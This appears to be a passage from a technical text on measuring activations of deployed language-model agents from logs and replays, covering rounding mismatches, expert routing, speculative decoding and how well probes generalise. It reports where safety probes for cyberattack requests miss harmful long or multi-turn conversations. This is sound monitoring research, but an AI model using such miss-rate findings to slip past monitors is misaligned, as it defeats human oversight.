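Suppose an agent chooses to search either database A or database B, but in 2% of cases the software falls back on the other one. If the agent chooses each database equally often, the correlation between its choice and the source of the results is 0.96. This multiplies the variance of each regression weight by $1/(1-0.96^2) \approx 12.8$. A log of 10,000 searches then estimates the weights about as precisely as 780 searches in which choice and source vary independently. The fallbacks may also be unrepresentative, for example if they happen only when one database is overloaded.

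The order of events helps with part of the problem, because a difference in activation between A and B that appears before the results arrive can't be a response to them.

Feedback can also build up over many turns. If an agent breaks a program early, its later observations are error messages and its later actions are repairs. A regression on recent events will then attribute hidden-unit activity to the latest error message, even though that activity depends on the earlier mistake. The company's monitoring can create another feedback loop. If the company blocks every call that a probe flags, the logs will contain no completed calls with high probe scores, which changes the relationship between those scores and the agent's actions.

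A researcher with the weights can break the loop by replaying the conversation with every combination of call and results, as in the replay experiments described earlier. But the log contains no tool response to a call the agent didn't make, so finding out what would have happened after a different call requires a working copy of the tools.

### Activations recomputed from logs

Replaying a transcript may not recover the original activations exactly, because computers round their results and the rounding can differ between the live run and the replay. In exact arithmetic the activations would match, since a transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens.

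One reason is that when sums are rounded, the result can depend on the order of addition. Many language models use the number format bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so $256 + 1$ rounds to 256. As a result, $(256 + 1) + 1 = 256$, while $256 + (1 + 1) = 258$. Programs often add in a more precise format and round afterwards, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

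Several things can make a replay add numbers in a different order from the original run, or round them differently. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, a model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates its reply one token at a time. A replay usually processes both the prompt and the reply in parallel. The order of additions can also depend on how many requests the server handles together (the batch size), which the log of a single conversation usually omits. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists further differences between fast serving programs and the more precise programs used for training. Serving programs may sum attention scores in a different order, store information about earlier tokens in only eight bits, and merge operations so that rounding happens at different points.

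#### How much activations change

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on activations directly. Khatri ran three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same texts, using three batch sizes and three number formats, and compared the activations $x_a$ and $x_b$ from each pair of runs by their relative distance,

$$\frac{\lVert x_a - x_b\rVert}{\lVert x_a\rVert}.$$

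In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the activations at the end of the prompt by a median of 0.5% to 1.3%, depending on the model. In float16, which has three more binary digits of precision, the change was about eight times smaller. In 32-bit arithmetic, almost all the activations of the two larger models at the end of the prompt were identical across batch sizes.

Khatri also trained probes to classify the texts, for example as spam, and counted how often a probe's classification differed between two runs. At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of classifications differed. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% did, mostly because the generated text had begun to differ between runs. The rate was 0.15% where the generated tokens matched and 12.9% where they didn't.

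A replay feeds the recorded tokens back to the model, so the 0.15% is the more relevant figure if the log is complete. Many logs omit the system prompt, the model's reasoning or the markers between turns. Replaying such a log gives the model a different input from the one it originally received, so the error could be much larger.

Accuracy is a poor measure of these differences. At the twentieth token, the probes' accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because changes from wrong to right nearly cancelled changes from right to wrong. Khatri therefore recommends comparing individual verdicts.

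Both of Khatri's runs used the same software and generated their replies token by token. A real replay often changes the software and processes the reply's tokens in parallel, so the mismatch may be larger. Campos and colleagues found that repeating an analysis on another machine changed its AUROC by up to 0.02.

A 1% change in activation will hardly affect the measured onset of a unit that jumps from 0 to 1. Such a change matters more for weak signals, such as a trace of which tool the model called ten tokens earlier. A researcher can measure how much the signal varies from rounding alone by replaying the same transcript several times with different batch sizes.

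#### Models that select experts

Replay is less reliable for mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router selects.

*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared vLLM with a replay in the Transformers library, using the same weights. It measured next-token probabilities and the router's selections, not the activations. The differences in log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.079 in an ordinary model, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.08 in probability, and 0.336 in a mixture-of-experts model, a factor of 1.40.

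The router in this model selected four experts in each of 24 layers. On average, the two programs selected different sets in 3.69 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of token positions. The standard deviation rose from 0.240 where they agreed in every layer to 0.457 where they disagreed in seven or more. Even where they agreed in every layer, the mismatch was larger than in the ordinary model, perhaps because they had disagreed at earlier tokens. Both programs processed the preceding text in parallel, so these figures don't include any effect of generating it token by token.

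If the router skips an expert during the replay, the hidden units inside that expert have no activation at all, even if they were strongly active in the live run. The company can prevent this by recording the router's selections and imposing them on the replay.

#### Why matching probabilities can mislead

Some logs include the probability of each token, which offers a simple way to check a replay. But the check is weak when the model is confident. Li, Xu and colleagues show that if rounding changes every logit by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ changes by at most about

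$$2\epsilon(1-p).$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 0.18 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.002 for one with a probability of 0.99. The probabilities of high-probability tokens can therefore match closely even when the logits and the activations that produce them differ.

A better comparison uses log-odds. If $p$ is the token's probability in the replay and $q$ its probability in the live run, the difference is

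$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

In the mixture-of-experts model that Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested, the typical size of the difference in log-odds varied by a factor of only 1.8 across levels of confidence, compared with about 320,000 for the difference in log-probability. Log-odds still fail when the stored probability has been rounded to exactly 1.

#### Drafts that leave no trace

Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small network drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first rejection and replaces the rejected one. *GrowMTP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final text contains neither the rejected drafts nor the boundaries between rounds of drafting. Replaying the text therefore can't fully reconstruct the drafting network's states.

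A replay can still recover the main model's activations for the tokens that the server kept, apart from rounding differences, but not the activations computed for rejected tokens. This is usually harmless, but it can make a live recording disagree with a replay. If the draft began a tool call that the main model rejected, the live recording will contain activations for a call the agent never made. Recording software should mark or discard these activations.

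Even a perfect replay can't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues note that matching activations show only that the activations are consistent with the text, since anyone can run a model on text from another source. A log used to study actions should therefore record which tokens the model sampled and which the software inserted.

### Recording activations during generation

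The company can avoid replay by saving activations while the model generates its reply. Desai, Huang and Zhu did this in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) for models with up to 70 billion parameters, spread over four GPUs. Their largest model produces 8,192 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, so saving one kind of activation for 1,500 tokens takes about 980 million numbers, or 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. A million such conversations would take 2 petabytes, so the company would probably save only some layers, some conversations or the scores of its probes.

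Recording activations need not slow the model much. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies activations into a separate buffer and exports them in the background. It slowed the processing of stored requests by 0.4–6.8% and moderate live traffic by about 6%. When activations arrive faster than the system can export them, it either slows the model or skips some requests. Skipping requests could bias the sample towards quiet periods.

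Recording can also change the computation slightly, because the server may no longer be able to merge the operations on either side of the recording point. In the small model that Yu, Xiong and colleagues checked, most recording points left the output exactly the same, but recording attention queries or keys in bfloat16 changed the output. Attention scores were unavailable because the fast attention code never stores them.

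### Long and multi-turn conversations

A probe or threshold from the laboratory may fail in deployment even when the activations are accurate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts. The table shows how often three of the probes missed harmful requests.

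| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% |
| Attention, a weighted average | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Attention, highest average over ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 26% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 10 and every other token scores −0.1. The average is 0.91 in a prompt of 500 tokens but −0.10 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, so a probe with a threshold of zero misses the second. The third probe avoids this by averaging over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average.

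Using the highest score creates the opposite risk, because a long prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would set it off. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested missed no harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless ones. The third probe in the table flagged 1.2%. The same problem arises when a researcher sets the threshold for an "active" unit in short trials and applies it to long transcripts.

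Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much. The probe still missed 29% of harmful multi-turn conversations. Two other probes missed only 3% and 5% of these, but flagged at least 70% of harmless ones. The new designs thus largely solved the problem of long prompts but not that of multi-turn conversations, even though the training data included such conversations.

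Campos and colleagues asked each model whether its own programs were correct and trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was right. When they tested probes trained on competition problems on practical programming tasks, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.48 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.83 to 0.48 for gpt-oss, no better than guessing. Probes trained on the practical tasks themselves reached only 0.64 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.51 for gpt-oss. Since a linear probe could find hardly any signal in gpt-oss on these tasks, the drop for that model is weak evidence that the original probe had learned something too narrow.

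Changing the programming language lowered the AUROC less, from 0.76 to 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.77 to 0.67 for gpt-oss. Campos and colleagues also looked for directions that control the model's answer by swapping parts of its activations between programs. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC of a probe restricted to six such directions fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 when the language changed. But restricting the probe this way gave no significant advantage in gpt-oss, and the restricted Qwen3-Coder probe also fell to about 0.48 on the practical tasks. Finding a direction through interventions therefore doesn't ensure that a probe on it will work on new data.

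### How to judge a claim about a deployed model

Someone who reads that a unit in a deployed model "encodes the action" can ask the company for the following:

1. The exact version of the model, its number format, the serving software and any evidence that the tested copy matches the deployed one.
2. The source of the activations. For a replay, this includes how much they vary between repeated replays and, in a mixture-of-experts model, whether the router's selections matched.
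3. A complete token log that separates what the model sampled from what users, tools and software supplied.
4. The spread of the delay between observation and action, and the correlation between them.
5. Results for repeated answers to the same prompt, and separate results for long conversations and conversations with several turns.
6. The effect of changing the unit, if the claim is that the model uses it.

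An outsider who can't get this information about a closed model should answer "not determined", however many conversations are available. The next table assumes the analyst has the weights and replays the logs unchanged.

| Claim | Can logs support it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can predict the tool call | Yes, for conversations like those in the logs | Repeated answers to the same prompt |
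| The unit isn't a record of the call | Yes, if it changes before the call begins | Little else |
| The unit is observation-locked or action-locked | Only if the delay varies for reasons unrelated to the request | Random delays |
| The unit follows the chosen tool and not the request | Only if the model often chooses different tools for similar requests | A changed tool list |
| The model uses the unit | No | Changing the unit's activation |

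"Not determined" is also the right answer when the delay is constant, when the observation always predicts the action, or when the effect is no larger than the variation between replays. It differs from "mixed", which is a positive finding about the unit's timing.

An invented example is a banking assistant that looks up a customer's account. In the laboratory it reasons in writing before each lookup call, and the delay between request and call has a standard deviation of 20 tokens. One unit switches on about three tokens before the call. Over 100 trials, its onset scatters around the regression line with a standard deviation of two tokens, so the standard error of the slope is $2/(20\sqrt{100}) = 0.01$. The slope is 0.99, so the researchers correctly classify the unit as action-locked.

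To save time, the bank deploys the assistant without written reasoning. In 50,000 logged lookups, the unit always switches on one token after the request ends, and the call always begins three tokens after that. This three-token lead matches the laboratory result, but it can't show whether the unit's timing follows the request or the call, because the gap between the two is always four tokens. Without variation in that gap, the slope is undefined, and another 50,000 lookups like these wouldn't help.

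The weights are the same in both settings, but different things may activate the unit. In the laboratory, the reasoning usually ended with a sentence such as "I should look up the account", and a unit that detected this sentence would have had a slope close to 1. The deployed assistant never writes the sentence, so something else must activate the unit there. It could be preparation for the call, the kind of request, or the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the unit stays inactive for requests that need no lookup, the marker alone can't be the cause, but either of the other two still could be.

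In the logs, the unit switches on before the call, so it isn't a record of the call or a response to its result. It is still unclear whether the unit is action-locked in the deployed assistant. To find out, the bank could rerun logged requests with neutral text of random length at the start of the reply, and see whether the unit's onset moves with the call. It could also remove the lookup tool while keeping the requests the same. The unit should then stay off if it prepares the lookup, but still switch on if it follows only the kind of request.
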